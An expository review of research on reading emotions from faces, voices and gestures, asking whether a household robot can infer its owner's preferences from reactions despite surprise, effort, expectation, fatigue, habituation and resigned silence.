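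*Constructionists* such as Lisa Feldman Barrett think that "anger" names a varied group of episodes with no fixed expression. An angry person might scowl to get past an obstacle in one situation and smile or laugh in another, depending on her goals, physical state and who is there. Constructionists therefore treat the variation as part of the emotion. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they argue that neither reliability nor specificity is high enough for anyone to read emotions from faces, and that researchers have not studied enough cultures and contexts.

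Le Mau and colleagues, who include Barrett, tested the two views with photographs of professional actors. Each actor had received a detailed scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. The researchers asked 839 people to rate the scenarios for 13 emotions, then checked whether the actors' faces matched the predicted expressions. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. One group of similar faces, with raised cheeks and smiling mouths, came from scenarios of happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

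Posed expressions are better evidence of how actors portray emotions than of what feelings do to faces. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) explain in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that a posed face cannot show whether expressions reveal feelings, because the person posing may not feel anything. This also weakens much of the older evidence for universal expressions. Two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources, which consisted mostly of posed faces.

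van Heijst and Kret (2025) think the two theories can complement each other because they address different questions about emotion. For a reaction model, the practical difference is in what to learn first. A designer who accepts basic emotions would start from the typical expressions and correct for social rules and habits. A constructionist would start from how this owner behaves in this kitchen. Both designers would need to know the context, and the low averages suggest that neither should expect to get far with a universal dictionary of faces.

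### Smiling at a broken web form

Posed and spontaneous smiles depend on partly separate nervous pathways. Dawel and colleagues describe patients who can smile on request but not at something pleasant, and others with the reverse problem. So posed faces may differ from natural ones in form as well as sincerity, and a model trained on posed faces can learn the wrong signs of feeling.

In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, Hoque and Picard (2011) directly compared acted and natural expressions of the two emotions. For the acted half, a simple on-screen avatar asked 15 employees of a large corporation to describe one of their most frustrating experiences, then one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show the emotion in their faces and speech.

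For the natural half, 27 other people, all graduate students, filled out a tedious web form. It rejected the date for being in the wrong format, though it hadn't specified one, and later required them to write at least 500 characters about themselves. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. The form also displayed a false claim that 94.5 per cent of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. After three attempts, the students had to solve a series of CAPTCHAs, and the program rejected every answer. They then had to look into the camera and explain why, unlike most participants, they had failed to finish on time. Finally, they watched a video of a laughing baby and told the camera a funny story.

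Three students guessed the purpose, which left 24 clips of frustration. About 10 per cent of the people acting frustration smiled, compared with about 90 per cent of the genuinely frustrated students, who reported being very frustrated. Almost everyone also smiled when delighted, so a smile had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for delight over frustration. The best of five classifiers, using both face and voice, correctly labelled 88 per cent of acted clips as frustration, delight or neutral, but only 48 per cent of natural ones. Always guessing "neutral" would have been right for 38 per cent of the natural clips.

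The two halves differed in more than sincerity, since they involved different people, and one group was recalling old frustrations while the other had just failed at a task. The 90 per cent figure comes from clips in which students explained their failure to a camera. The students were alone in the room, but may have smiled out of politeness or to cope. The figure shouldn't be applied to frustrated people in general, but a user explaining to a voice assistant what has gone wrong is in a rather similar position.

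In a follow-up, *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) tested whether timing could distinguish frustrated smiles from delighted ones. They took 20 smiles from students filling out the form and 14 from students watching the baby. They measured the strength of each smile in every frame and summarised it second by second, including how it compared with the peak and how steeply it rose or fell. Delighted smiles were stronger on average and often built up gradually. They lasted about 14 seconds, compared with 7 for frustrated ones.

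The best classifier was right 92 per cent of the time and identified every frustrated smile. Ten people who watched the clips without sound averaged 69 per cent, compared with the 59 per cent they would have scored by always answering "frustrated". They recognised 84 per cent of the delighted smiles but only 54 per cent of the frustrated ones.

The 92 per cent is promising, but 34 clips are too few to make it a reliable rate. Hoque and colleagues warn that training the classifier on all the clips but one and testing it on the one left out may overstate its accuracy. At least some students supplied more than one clip, so the classifier could have learned their personal habits. It could also have used the length of the smile, which may depend partly on how long a funny video lasts.

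Other work supports the general idea that movement matters. In *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*, muscle recordings showed that posed and spontaneous smiles differed in size and in how fast they began and ended. These differences separated the two more reliably than raised cheeks, which many people take as the mark of a genuine smile but also appeared in posed ones.

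### How well current software reads spontaneous faces

An older test of commercial software, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, found accuracies between 48 and 62 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for human observers. The two best programs were nearly as accurate as people on posed faces, but most programs were less accurate on spontaneous ones. For spontaneous expressions, *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* gives typical accuracy ranges of 15 to 65 per cent for people and 50 to 70 per cent for software.

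Newer models show a similar drop. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five models on children's faces. They were right 66 to 96 per cent of the time on posed studio photographs and 49 to 64 per cent on a more varied set. On video of spontaneous expressions, models that judged single frames and pooled the results performed close to chance. Most frames were neutral or caught the face between expressions, and talking moved the children's faces more than emotion did. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* concludes that such video needs models that follow changes over time, a conclusion that fits the results on smiles.

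General-purpose models that handle both images and text still often misread facial expressions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 of them on 11,072 images from four standard datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.6 per cent, where random guessing would score about 13. It recognised 82 per cent of happy faces, 49 per cent of angry ones and 9 per cent of contemptuous ones. GPT-5 scored only 23 per cent, mostly because it answered "neutral" when the picture was blurry. A reaction model with the same fault would record users with bad cameras as indifferent. A much smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained specially for faces beat the general ones.

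Some specialised systems recognise spontaneous facial expressions very well. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports 92.7 per cent on BP4D-Spontaneous, a dataset of three-dimensional recordings of 41 people reacting naturally. *Contrastive Language-Image Learning with Augmented Textual Prompts for 3D/4D FER* (2025) reports almost the same score, and 86 per cent for a model trained on a different dataset. But the 86 per cent covers only two tasks, one meant to bring out happiness and the other disgust, and people in a kitchen are not given set tasks or scanned in three dimensions. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, finds that reliability drops when models are used on unfamiliar people, cameras or datasets.

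*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found no consistent method for telling posed from spontaneous expressions across all emotions. For smiles, it treated parted lips and raised mouth corners without raised cheeks as a sign of posing. Yet in the joke experiment that Reisenzein and colleagues describe, 57 per cent of people smiled and only 23 per cent also raised their cheeks. A rule based on the cheeks could therefore dismiss more than half of those smiles as posed.

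The value of a high accuracy score also depends on the *ground truth*, the labels that a test treats as correct. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The experts agreed little with one another on most of the 40. Models scored from below to above the experts' level of agreement, depending on how Hallmen extracted the models' ratings. The portraits don't show real people, so even a perfect score would show only that a model rates faces as the experts do.

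### Voice and gesture

Voice might help where the face is ambiguous, but Hoque and Picard's classifiers scored only 48 per cent on natural clips even with 15 features of speech included, such as pitch, loudness and pauses. Hoque and Picard did not report how well voice worked alone. Speech software has traditionally been better at judging how excited a speaker is than whether the feeling is pleasant, a difference that researchers call the valence gap. This is a weakness for learning preferences, since a delighted shout and a furious one can be equally loud.

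Gestures raise a related problem. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, people recognised about 76 per cent of positive gestures and 77 per cent of negative ones. The best of three generative models recognised 85 per cent of positive gestures but only 59 per cent of negative ones. A robot with the same weakness would miss more of its owner's negative reactions than her positive ones.

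## Separating surprise and concentration from displeasure

When the robot turns up in the kitchen unannounced, its owner may frown before she has an opinion of the route. In the invented frown rates, surprise tripled how often she frowned at changes she liked. Experiments suggest that people frown more when something surprises them, though the effect is modest and psychologists disagree about its cause.

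### Frowning at trivia

In *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, Topolinski and Strack (2015) recorded facial muscle activity in 28 people as they read 44 trivia statements on a screen. Half were surprising, such as "Johnny Walker invented matches", and half were common knowledge, such as "women have a higher life expectancy than men". The researchers told participants that the electrodes measured skin conductance and asked them just to relax and read, so nobody had a reason to put on an expression.

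The corrugator, the frowning muscle, was more active during the surprising statements. The average difference was about half the typical person-to-person variation in that difference (d = 0.48). If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 68 per cent of people frown more at surprising statements than at ordinary ones. That figure is based on averages over 22 statements of each kind, and the difference would be much harder to detect for a single statement. Surprise had no significant effect on the muscles that raise the brows and the corners of the mouth.

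Topolinski and Strack suggest that information which doesn't fit what a person already knows is harder to process, and that this difficulty feels slightly unpleasant, which makes the person think more carefully. People can be surprised without having expected anything in particular, as when they run into a neighbour at a foreign airport. The unpleasant feeling may be unconscious, and it doesn't determine what the person finally thinks of the event.

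The evidence for this account is thin. The study had only 28 participants, and the test of whether surprise affected the three muscles differently fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The corrugator also tightens during mental effort, so the readers may have been working harder rather than feeling worse. Topolinski and Strack think this unlikely, because in earlier studies effort tightened the brow-raising muscle about as much as the corrugator, and here the brow-raising muscle did not respond. But such a small study could easily have missed a response. Some psychologists hold that surprise itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but Neta and Kim disagree.

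For a reaction model, it doesn't matter whether the readers frowned from faint displeasure or from effort. They were reading neutral facts, so a robot that treated the frown as a complaint would be wrong in both cases.

### Frowns of effort

People also frown when they are just thinking. In an earlier experiment that Topolinski and Strack describe, participants read groups of three words. Their corrugator muscles were more active when the words were unrelated, as in "ball book dream", than when they shared a theme, as in "salt deep foam", which all suggest the sea.

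Such expressions seem to be common outside the laboratory. Rozin and Cohen (2003) asked college students to report facial expressions they saw on other people. Confusion was among the states reported most often, and concentration and worry were also frequent. Neither confusion nor concentration is among the six emotions that most face-reading research has studied, which are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A program that must choose from those six cannot correctly label someone puzzling over a crossword, and lowered brows will tend to bias it towards anger or sadness.

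Comparing the face with a baseline removes part of the problem. Topolinski and Strack measured each person's muscle activity in the second before a statement appeared and subtracted it from the activity while the statement was on the screen. A robot could use its owner's expression just before it enters the kitchen as a baseline. This would cancel a frown she was already making at her crossword, but not one that begins as she tries to work out what the robot is doing. That second frown is about the robot and may mean that it should have announced itself, but it is little evidence of whether she minds the route.

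Some ergonomics researchers prefer to measure effort from the brow-raising muscle because pleasant and unpleasant feelings don't affect it. In principle, tension in both this muscle and the corrugator suggests effort, while tension in the corrugator alone suggests displeasure. But a household robot would have a camera rather than electrodes, so it couldn't measure this tension directly.

### The first seconds after a surprise

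If surprise causes the first expression and the outcome causes a later one, timing should help tell them apart. *The dynamics of surprise and curiosity* (Noordewier, 2016) describes experiments by Noordewier and Breugelmans that used faces from two Dutch television programmes. The eleven people shown had just seen their renovated garden for the first time or learned that an antique they owned was valuable. The researchers took a still picture at the moment of surprise and one in each of the next four seconds. They asked 119 people to rate the faces from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

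People who had just received good news looked slightly displeased at first, with an average rating of 3.39 on a scale with its midpoint at 4. The average dipped before reaching 4.37 four seconds later. However, there were only eleven people, all on television, and the ratings measure how they looked to strangers rather than how they felt.

*Surprise* (Noordewier and van Dijk, 2018) reports a more controlled test. In the first experiment, participants watched a series of pictures of buildings until an animated puppy appeared. In the second, a series of neutral faces ended with either a woman in a pig-nose mask making a funny face or a man with wounds on his face. Participants rated the puppy and the mask as pleasant and the wounded man as unpleasant, and found all three very surprising. Coders recorded certain facial movements during the eight seconds after the surprising image appeared.

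| Surprise | People | Smiled | Lowered their brows | Showed none of the coded movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 52 | 22 (42%) | 9 (17%) | 23 (44%) |
| Funny mask | 60 | 35 (58%) | 1 (2%) | 25 (42%) |
| Wounded man | 52 | 8 (15%) | 14 (27%) | 27 (52%) |

In the second experiment, face-reading software detected no difference between the two groups' expressions during the first two seconds. The expressions began to diverge between two and four seconds and differed clearly after that. With the puppy, expressions did not become reliably more positive until six to eight seconds had passed. Noordewier and van Dijk suggest that a puppy among buildings is harder to make sense of than one odd face among other faces. By the same reasoning, the owner might need longer to make sense of the robot in an unfamiliar room than of an unfamiliar basket in its usual place.

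The table also shows that a frown's value as evidence depends heavily on the kind of surprise. The rate of frowning at the wounded man was about 16 times the rate at the mask, although that ratio rests on a single frown at the mask. It was only 1.6 times the rate at the puppy. This second ratio is rough because the puppy and the wounded man come from separate experiments, but it would be risky to assume that people rarely frown at welcome surprises.

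Noordewier and van Dijk did not find the systematic early frown that Topolinski and Strack's account predicts. Most faces hardly moved at first, and nobody showed the full classic expression of surprise. The frowns came three to five seconds after the event on average. Electrodes may have detected muscle activity too faint to see, or a few expressive people may have produced the average effect. Noordewier and van Dijk cite an experiment by Reisenzein et al. (2006) in which people's corrugator activity rose slightly when they unexpectedly saw a photograph of themselves, and their smiling muscle became active one to three seconds later.

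Hesitation is also an unreliable sign of displeasure. In *Approach and Avoidance During Routine Behavior and During Surprise*, people who unexpectedly saw a picture of an animal took longer to begin the movement their task required. They were slower with pleasant animals than with threatening ones, though the statistical support for that difference was weaker. A robot that treated a pause as reluctance might therefore misread pleased users more often than alarmed ones.

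### Surprise when a robot succeeds

Surprise can even be a sign that the system has done well. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people, 12 of them healthcare workers, who used a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley that holds emergency supplies. Participants asked the cart for an item, and it used speech and lights to direct them to a drawer. They believed the cart worked by itself, but an operator was controlling it.

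In most sessions the cart worked properly once and failed four times, in random order. It told people to open "the drawer" without saying which, answered three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or claimed not to understand. Afterwards, participants watched recordings of themselves and chose the main emotion they had felt each time. Of the 214 interactions, Batra and colleagues analysed the 189 that involved only one kind of outcome.

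| Main emotion reported | 36 successes | 153 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 11 (31%) | 8 (5%) |
| Relief | 9 (25%) | 3 (2%) |
| Confidence | 6 (17%) | 10 (7%) |
| Confusion | 2 (6%) | 47 (31%) |
| Annoyance | 2 (6%) | 40 (26%) |
| Frustration | 2 (6%) | 31 (20%) |

People reported surprise about six times as often after a success as after a failure. Since the cart failed four times out of five, they may have come to expect failure and been surprised when it worked. If so, surprise at success should have been more common late in the session. Batra and colleagues found no clear trend in surprise overall, but 11 surprised reports after successes are too few to test this explanation.

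The word "surprise" may explain part of the result. In another of Noordewier's experiments, people rated photographs of surprised faces 3.72 out of 7 without a caption and 4.25 when the word "surprise" appeared underneath. Captions made no significant difference to ratings of frightened, sad or happy faces. People caught equally off guard might therefore choose "surprise" if the cart works and "confusion" if it is broken.

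The cart study also suggests that confusion is sometimes useful evidence. Participants reported it five or six times as often after failures as after successes, most often when the cart named no drawer or the wrong one. Confusion fell from 45 per cent of first trials as the session went on, while frustration rose to 28 per cent by the fourth. The failures came in random order, so a change in the faults is unlikely to explain this shift. Participants probably got used to the fact that the cart could fail and then minded the failures more. These figures are for emotions that participants remembered and named, so they can't be used directly as rates for facial expressions.

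### Reactions to the gap between outcome and expectation

Suppose Ana and Ben both value an outcome at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but Ana expected something worth 8 and Ben something worth 2. If their reactions depend only on the difference between outcome and expectation, Ana's is 6 − 8 = −2 and Ben's is 6 − 2 = +4, so Ana frowns and Ben smiles. A system that treated these reactions as preferences would withdraw the outcome from Ana and keep it for Ben, though both value it equally.

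We can't infer how much someone values an outcome from a single reaction without more information. A reaction of −2 fits someone who values the outcome at 6 and expected 8, but also someone who values it at 1 and expected 3. Expectations can also change with experience. If Ana and Ben each close half the remaining gap between what they expect and how they value the outcome every time it recurs, her next two reactions are −1 and −0.5, and his are +2 and +1. Both people's reactions shrink towards zero, though they still value the outcome at 6.

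People give deliberate feedback in a similar way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, when they asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog detoured around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. Each worker watched one of these behaviours for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared how the workers rated its first step on a slider from −50 to 50.

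Workers rated the same step +9.8 on average if they had seen the bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen the alright dog and −10.8 if they had seen the good dog. They tended to praise it when it improved on bad behaviour and punish it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total from following the agent's current policy in that situation. If the detour is worth 6, its advantage is +4 for a dog whose usual behaviour is worth 2 and −2 for a dog whose usual behaviour is worth 8. These values match Ben's and Ana's reactions, except that the baseline is each dog's usual behaviour instead of a person's expectations.

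The experiment only partly supports this model. A dog that always takes the detour gains no advantage by taking it again, so the workers who had watched the alright dog should have rated the step near zero. They gave it −18.3, which did not differ significantly from the rating for the good dog. They seem to have compared the dog with the shortest path as well as with its own past behaviour. The slider ratings were also deliberate judgements, and facial expressions may depend on expectations in some other way.

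The learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An agent's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. When feedback f arrives for an action, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a),

where α sets the size of the step and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which the action becomes more probable. Praise therefore makes the action more common, punishment makes it rarer and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, stops common actions from gaining more influence just because the agent tries them more often.

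TAMER, the earlier button-press method, treats feedback as a fixed property of the action. If a trainer gradually stops praising a move that the agent has mastered, TAMER can lower its estimate of the move and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with a robot. In COACH, weaker praise leads to smaller changes in the policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later variant of COACH settles on a stable policy if the feedback equals the advantage.

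That proof uses the fact that V is the average of Q over the actions the agent tends to take, so the advantages of those actions average out to zero, however good or bad the policy is. If users reacted purely to advantage, a robot whose behaviour they valued at 2 and one they valued at 8 would get the same average reaction once everyone knew what to expect, and anyone monitoring user satisfaction could not tell the two apart from that average.

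### Recovering the preference

For Ana and Ben, knowing what they expected would be enough. Adding the expectation back to the reaction gives 8 − 2 = 6 for her and 2 + 4 = 6 for him. A robot could sometimes ask its owner what she thinks it will do next and how she would feel about it. It could also use its own recent behaviour as a first guess at her expectations. MacGlashan and colleagues assume that trainers form their idea of an agent's policy by watching it. A guess based on recent behaviour will be poor for a new owner, whose expectations may come from an advertisement or a previous robot.

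A second method is to compare the first moments of a reaction with what follows. People usually press a feedback button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Recording faces in the same window would capture only the period in which good and bad surprises looked alike in Noordewier and van Dijk's second experiment. Their results suggest recording for about eight seconds and giving more weight to the later part. But a robot may do several other things in that time, which makes it harder to tell which action the person is reacting to. Around half the people in both experiments also showed none of the coded movements, and this method can't help with them.

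The robot can also repeat the kitchen trip until it is familiar. If the owner still frowns during the twentieth trip, surprise is an unlikely explanation. If she stops frowning, she may have liked the route all along, or she may have adjusted her expectations to a route she dislikes. Switching between routes in both directions helps to separate these two possibilities. Suppose she values the hallway at 6 and the kitchen at 4, is used to whichever route the robot took last, and loses 1 point whenever the route changes.

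| Change of route | Effect of preference | Effect of surprise | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway to kitchen | 4 − 6 = −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Kitchen to hallway | 6 − 4 = +2 | −1 | +1 |

The two reactions average −1, which is the effect of surprise. Half the difference between them is 2, which is how much more she values the hallway. An owner who only disliked change would react with −1 both times. The calculation assumes that the two changes are equally surprising, so the robot would have to stay with each route long enough for her to get used to it.

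The last method is to infer both what a person wanted and what she believed. Even young children do some of this. According to *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, toddlers understand that a happy person has got what she wanted, and preschoolers connect a surprised face with a mistaken belief. If Ana looks delighted while she waits and disappointed when the outcome arrives, an observer can conclude that she was expecting something better. If her first expression reflects her hope for an outcome worth 8 to her, and her second reflects a shortfall of 2, the observer can work out that the actual outcome was worth 6.

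Wu and colleagues varied whether a character wanted an outcome, expected it and caused it. Participants could tell what she wanted from her reactions, and a model that combined the evidence using Bayes' rule matched their judgements with correlations of at least .95. But when she had caused the outcome by an action that was improbable given what she wanted and believed, participants failed to recover her beliefs. This is a problem for robots, because people often press the wrong button or give an instruction they didn't mean, and a model that assumes sensible actions will then misjudge what they expected.

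An unchanging expression can also be hard to interpret. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression was equally pleasant or unpleasant before and after the outcome, the children could tell what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed. She might keep smiling because she got what she expected, or because she got something else and liked it just as much. When the expression changed, older children did better than younger ones. Adults inferred both beliefs and desires in all conditions, so a steady expression doesn't make the task impossible.

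Both sets of experiments gave participants the characters' emotional reactions, whereas a robot has to detect a reaction first, often on a face that barely moves. Surprise by itself also reveals only what the observer believed, as *When Success Is Surprising* points out. In that research, six- to eight-year-olds could use an observer's surprise at someone's success to judge that person's competence, but younger children could not. The inference works if the observer is well informed, like a teacher who knows a pupil. If the owner looks astonished that her laundry has arrived at all, the robot can infer that she had little faith in it, but not which route she would prefer.

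## Separating fatigue, habituation and silence from contentment

By the robot's twentieth trip through the kitchen, its owner has stopped frowning and keeps reading as it rolls past. She may be content with the route, or too tired that evening to react to anything. She may also have shown *habituation*, a weakening response to an event that keeps recurring. Habituation doesn't require liking the event, since people stop noticing a noisy fridge without coming to enjoy the noise. Or she may have complained several times, seen nothing change and given up on being understood. The robot should keep the route if she is content, but it should have changed it weeks ago if she has given up.

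### Reactions that fade during a session

In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) released recordings of people with two different robots. In the first set, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, over about 35 minutes. The player and the robot usually shot the enemies on their own sides of the screen, but the robot's spaceship sometimes crossed over to help. Candon and colleagues used software to estimate the strength of each action unit in the player's face while the robot's spaceship was on the player's side, and summed the values as a rough measure of expressiveness.

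Players' faces were more active during the robot's visits in games 3 and 4 than in games 5 and 6, but the robot had changed its behaviour in between. It never crossed over in games 1 and 2, made three visits per game in games 3 and 4, and made only one per game in games 5 and 6, at the end, after clearing its own side. Players may have reacted less to these late visits because they found them less distracting. Games 3 and 4 allow a fairer comparison because the robot followed the same strategy in both. Faces were more active during the first of those six visits than during the last. Habituation could explain this, but so could tiredness, or surprise at the first visit after two games without any.

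Smiles and frowns both raise the total, so a fall could mean that players were less pleased, less annoyed or both.

In the second set, a robot photographer called Shutter took six pictures of each of 40 people. Before each picture it performed four actions, such as telling a joke, telling the person to relax or turning its face away. A program chose the actions at random, with some more likely than others, so a change in the robot's behaviour is less likely to explain any trend. Over the 24 actions people became slightly less expressive, though the correlations were low. Within each group of four actions they became more expressive, perhaps because they were preparing for the photograph. Tiredness alone would not make people more expressive before each picture, but it could still cause the slow decline over the 24 actions.

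Neither study can separate fatigue from habituation, because both increase with time. Candon and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that models should take the history of an interaction into account. Many existing models use only a single frame or a short stretch of video, so they would treat a faint smile the same way in the first minute and the fortieth.

Deliberate feedback fades too, as it did in all four versions of the museum experiment by Li and colleagues. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a sensible reason to reduce feedback, which they call "diminishing returns". A trainer can save effort, and avoid having to announce that training is over, by praising a good habit less and less as the agent adopts it, in which case the fall in feedback is a sign of success.

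*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research in which a learner could get more frequent feedback by making mistakes, so evidently not all of the trainers had stopped paying attention.

### Evidence on tiredness

Experiments on sleep loss offer more direct evidence about tiredness, but few have measured facial movement. Tamm, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *A combined fMRI and EMG study of emotional contagion following partial sleep*, cite one in which people who had gone without sleep moved their faces less during sad and amusing films than people who had slept. The reduction was larger for the amusing films. The two groups' reported feelings did not differ significantly. If this is typical, a tired owner will look less pleased than she is, but the experiment had only 23 participants.

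Tired people may also react late. Schwarz, Popp and colleagues (2013), in *Shortened night sleep impairs facial responsiveness to emotional stimuli*, tested 33 students after eight hours of sleep and after four. The students had to respond to emotional pictures with facial muscles that either matched or contradicted the picture's mood, and they were slower after the short night. These were deliberate movements, so the result may not apply to spontaneous smiles and frowns. If it does, a robot that stops recording at a fixed time after each action will miss more of its owner's reactions when she is tired.

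Tamm and colleagues expected short sleep to weaken facial responses but found no significant effect. Volunteers aged 20 to 30 or 65 to 75 looked at happy, angry and neutral faces after a full night's sleep and after about three hours' sleep, while electrodes recorded the muscles used for smiling and frowning. The volunteers did report feeling less happy after the short night. However, the experiment measured how far people copy expressions in photographs, which is different from reacting to an event that affects them. The volunteers were also lying in a brain scanner, which interferes with muscle recordings, and the researchers had to discard 30 recordings of the frowning muscle because of noise.

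Sleep loss changes what people feel as well as what they show. In *Sleep loss and emotion*, Palmer, Bower and colleagues pooled 154 experiments with 5,717 participants. Every type of sleep loss reduced positive feelings (by 0.27 to 1.14 standard deviations) and made people feel less stirred by emotional material (by 0.20 to 0.53). Results for negative feelings were mixed. The researchers had planned to include facial expressions but dropped them because the studies were too few and too varied.

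A muted expression after a bad night's sleep may therefore accurately reflect muted feeling and still be a poor guide to preference. The owner who barely smiles at her clean laundry still wants it. It is unknown how far this applies to ordinary tiredness at the end of a working day, or to boredom after 40 minutes with a robot.

### Giving up after repeated failures

Reactions do not always fade with repetition. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) summarises *"I'm done"*, an experiment in which 26 people talked to a robot that failed several times in a row. Their reactions grew stronger. At first people seemed confused and changed how they spoke to the robot. Later they raised their eyebrows, pursed their lips, sounded impatient or hesitated before speaking. Users of the robotic crash cart also moved from confusion towards frustration.

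Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) report in *Calling for Backup* that some of the adults in "I'm done" abandoned the interaction. Their study repeated the experiment with 59 children aged eight to ten. At the end of a short session, a robot called Simon asked each child to tell it to fetch the researcher. Whatever the child said, a hidden operator made Simon reply that it didn't understand. Simon was meant to do this three times before agreeing to call the researcher.

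The children repeated themselves, simplified the request, slowed down or became more polite. By the third failure, their confusion had turned to frustration, and they took longer to respond. Many more of them disengaged after the second failure, usually by saying nothing or looking around for the researcher. Some stopped talking to Simon altogether, so the researchers ended the experiment early. A system that counted only complaints would have recorded an improvement when these children gave up.

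The reactions probably differed from those in the Space Invaders games because a player could ignore an unneeded visit and carry on, while a child could not finish until Simon understood. The time scale also differed, since the run of failures lasted 36 seconds on average. Habituation seems more likely when the person doesn't have to respond to an event, and frustration more likely when the event blocks what she is trying to do. The kitchen route could lead to either, depending on whether the robot just passes behind the owner's chair or makes her get up.

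These patterns can help a reaction model distinguish resignation from contentment. An owner who has given up should have a history of complaints, rephrased requests or growing impatience before she went quiet, which a contented owner need not have. But this history is useful only if the model can recognise later reactions, which differ from early ones. In "I'm done", Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each person. Models trained on reactions to all the failures could tell video frames before the first failure from later frames with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Models trained only on reactions to the first failure were 74 per cent accurate when the test involved later failures.

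Silence does not always follow frustration, and it may not mean that the person thinks badly of the system. Earlier in the session, Simon interrupted some of the children while they were answering a question. Of the 25 whose reactions Parreira and colleagues could analyse, 21 moved on to the next question. Neither the interruptions nor the whole series of failures made a significant difference to how the children rated the robot. Perhaps the children did not mind, or perhaps the five-question survey was too crude to show that they did. The children who turned away from Simon had given up on getting through to it, but they did not necessarily dislike it.

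### People who notice a mistake and show nothing

The best evidence on silence comes from Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*. They recorded 240 conversations in which 40 people talked to Furhat, a robot with a human-like head. Furhat explained recipes and asked questions, and its script included deliberate mistakes in which it interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made irrelevant comments. After replying to each thing Furhat said, people used a button to show whether they thought it was a mistake.

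These button presses served as ground truth, so the labels recorded what the users themselves thought at the time. Earlier studies had mostly relied on outside observers, or had assumed that people would perceive every scripted error as an error. Observers can label only what they can see, so a dataset built on their judgements will leave out people who were dissatisfied but kept a straight face, and a model may look accurate on it because those cases are missing.

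Janssens and colleagues divided the REPAIR-Corpus recordings into 2,600 exchanges, 27 per cent of which people had marked as mistakes. For each exchange, a program found the three moments when the face moved most, and a neural network classified a second of video around each. They tested the network on people who were not in its training data.

They scored the model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mistake than to a randomly chosen exchange without one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.48.

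A poor model could have caused this result, so Janssens and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 139 short online clips of people who looked either clearly confused or neutral. Its AUC was 0.78, which shows that the approach can detect obvious facial confusion. But the test set had only about 28 clips, and they were so short that the model didn't need to search for the important moments. On the robot conversations, that search had found only 30 of the 49 moments that people had marked by hand, so it may have discarded some useful expressions before they reached the neural network.

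The test with human raters avoids that problem. Seventeen people watched 20 complete exchanges without sound, six of which the user had marked as mistakes. The raters were right 56 per cent of the time on average, with individual scores from 35 to 70 per cent. Always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70 per cent. The raters agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa was −0.012, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

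Raters labelled 50 per cent of the real mistakes as mistakes, but also 41 per cent of the other exchanges. A "mistake" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (0.50 ÷ 0.41). Across the whole collection, it would raise the probability of a mistake from 27 to 31 per cent, and a "no mistake" verdict would lower it to 24 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 20 clips, but they suggest that a better face-reading program would not have helped much, since users' faces showed little sign of whether a mistake had occurred.

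Janssens and colleagues suggest that the button itself may have caused this, because people who can report a mistake by pressing it may feel less need to frown. Furhat also never responded to people's expressions, so they had little reason to keep making them, and its mistakes had no consequences. In "I'm done", the robot's failures did get in the way of the conversation, and Liu and colleagues' models had already been given other reactions from the same person. Both differences would make mistakes easier to detect.

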